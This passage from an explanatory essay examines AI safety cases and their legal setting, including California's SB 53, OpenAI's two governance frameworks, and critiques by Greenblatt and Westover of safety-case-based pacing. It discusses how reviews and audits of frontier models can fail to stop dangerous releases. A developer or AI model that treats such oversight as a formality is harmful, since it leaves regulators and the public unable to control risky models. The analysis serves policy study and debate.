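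California's law is less specific. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. At release, the developer must publish a summary of those assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A company could meet all these requirements even if its reviews never changed anything, as long as it carried them out as described.

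Neither state requires official approval before a release. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve each one in advance.

### Does legal exposure make companies more candid?

SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking any promise in a framework could violate the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less.

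OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and identifies several differences:

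- The older framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical capability, and the newer one leaves this out.
- The older framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards. Under the newer one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older framework covers models used inside the company, while the newer one mostly covers models released outside it.

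OpenAI had a legitimate reason to separate its legal duties from its voluntary ones, since a company that risks fines over ambitious promises may stop making them. But the stronger commitments are in the framework that is harder to enforce. An outsider who wants to know whether a safety case could stop a training run should therefore check which framework contains the rule.

Other legal duties encourage candour. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Investors can also sue a company that hides a known risk when it sells shares. This liability may help explain why Anthropic made its share prospectus more frank about its research threshold in the autumn of 2026.

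The law's effect therefore depends on what it punishes. If it punishes broken promises, it encourages vague ones. Penalties for concealing risks encourage disclosure, though lawyers can make a disclosure too general to be useful.

Written dissents are especially risky for a company, because if M later caused a large loss, the victims' lawyers would want to see the memo that had predicted it. A cautious company might ask employees to raise their objections in person, which would leave decision-makers with no written objection to answer. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a written dissent and letting companies submit it confidentially to a regulator. They could also require specific answers, as the EU code does, so that a developer can't avoid liability just by saying less.

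### Will companies change what they do?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have a real but relatively small effect on companies, and an especially small one on less responsible companies. He doubts that companies will manage to write convincing safety cases if AI advances quickly, or that they will slow down on their own when they can't. He also worries about tests that would support a safety case if they came out well but wouldn't change what anyone did if they indicated danger. Such tests don't inform a decision, just as a review doesn't if nobody acts on the problems it flags.

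The earlier numbers show why a company might behave like this. After a flag, the model has a 44% chance of being unsafe. If the company keeps the whole gain from release, it still does better to ignore the flag as long as it expects to bear less than about 1.29 of the loss of 5, or roughly a quarter. The penalties in SB 53 hardly change this. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

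The newest sceptical argument is about using safety cases to control the pace of AI development. Under the scheme that Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if they are unconvinced. Westover's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe.
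2. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements about confusing and controversial arguments.
3. There would be strong pressure to continue development.
4. Auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

This conclusion depends on the third premise, that people under pressure will lower the standard instead of waiting. The first premise is not enough by itself because the burden of proof is on the developer. If nobody can make a convincing case, every case for a dangerous model should fail and the developer should wait. There is some reason to believe the third premise, since Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in public use after METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. METR had other grounds for thinking that the risk was very low, but the example does show that a safety case's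 own argument can fail without changing what the company does.

Westover also objects that a check at deployment comes too late. Spies might steal a company's methods before it deploys anything dangerous, and a company that plans to stop just short of danger may find that it is less able to stop than it thought. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this objection by requiring a safety case before training. They do less about the theft of research ideas, which could happen even if every training run were safe.

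Westover also worries that companies would avoid releasing models or running revealing tests because a bad result could stop their work. Reviewers can limit this by treating a missing test as a gap in the case, but only if they know enough about the model to notice the gap, and only for companies that take part.

As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simple legal limits, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for that research. An inspector could check compliance without judging a long argument. But the rules would apply equally to well-controlled and poorly controlled models, and legislators would have to pass them first. Westover still wants governments to consider the risks of particular models and researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. Both would need arguments and evidence much like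 those in a safety case.

Defenders can also point to smaller decisions. The changes OpenAI made on outsiders' advice before releasing the gpt-oss models improved the evidence behind the release, though they didn't stop it. Safety cases may have most of their effect at this level, where an extra test or a new safeguard is far less disruptive than a missed launch. This is compatible with Joshua Clymer's hope that safety cases will make researchers think more clearly, provided that the clearer thinking changes what they build.

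A document can also inform people outside the company. Clymer and Greenblatt both prefer risk reports for now, partly because a report can describe danger without having to argue that a model is safe. A government might use such a report to decide on new rules even if the developer had already made its own decision.

The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be a company giving up a profitable release or training run, before any incident, because a reviewer found a flaw in the safety case. The two delays Kolter described might qualify. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its power to delay models, which would help settle the question.
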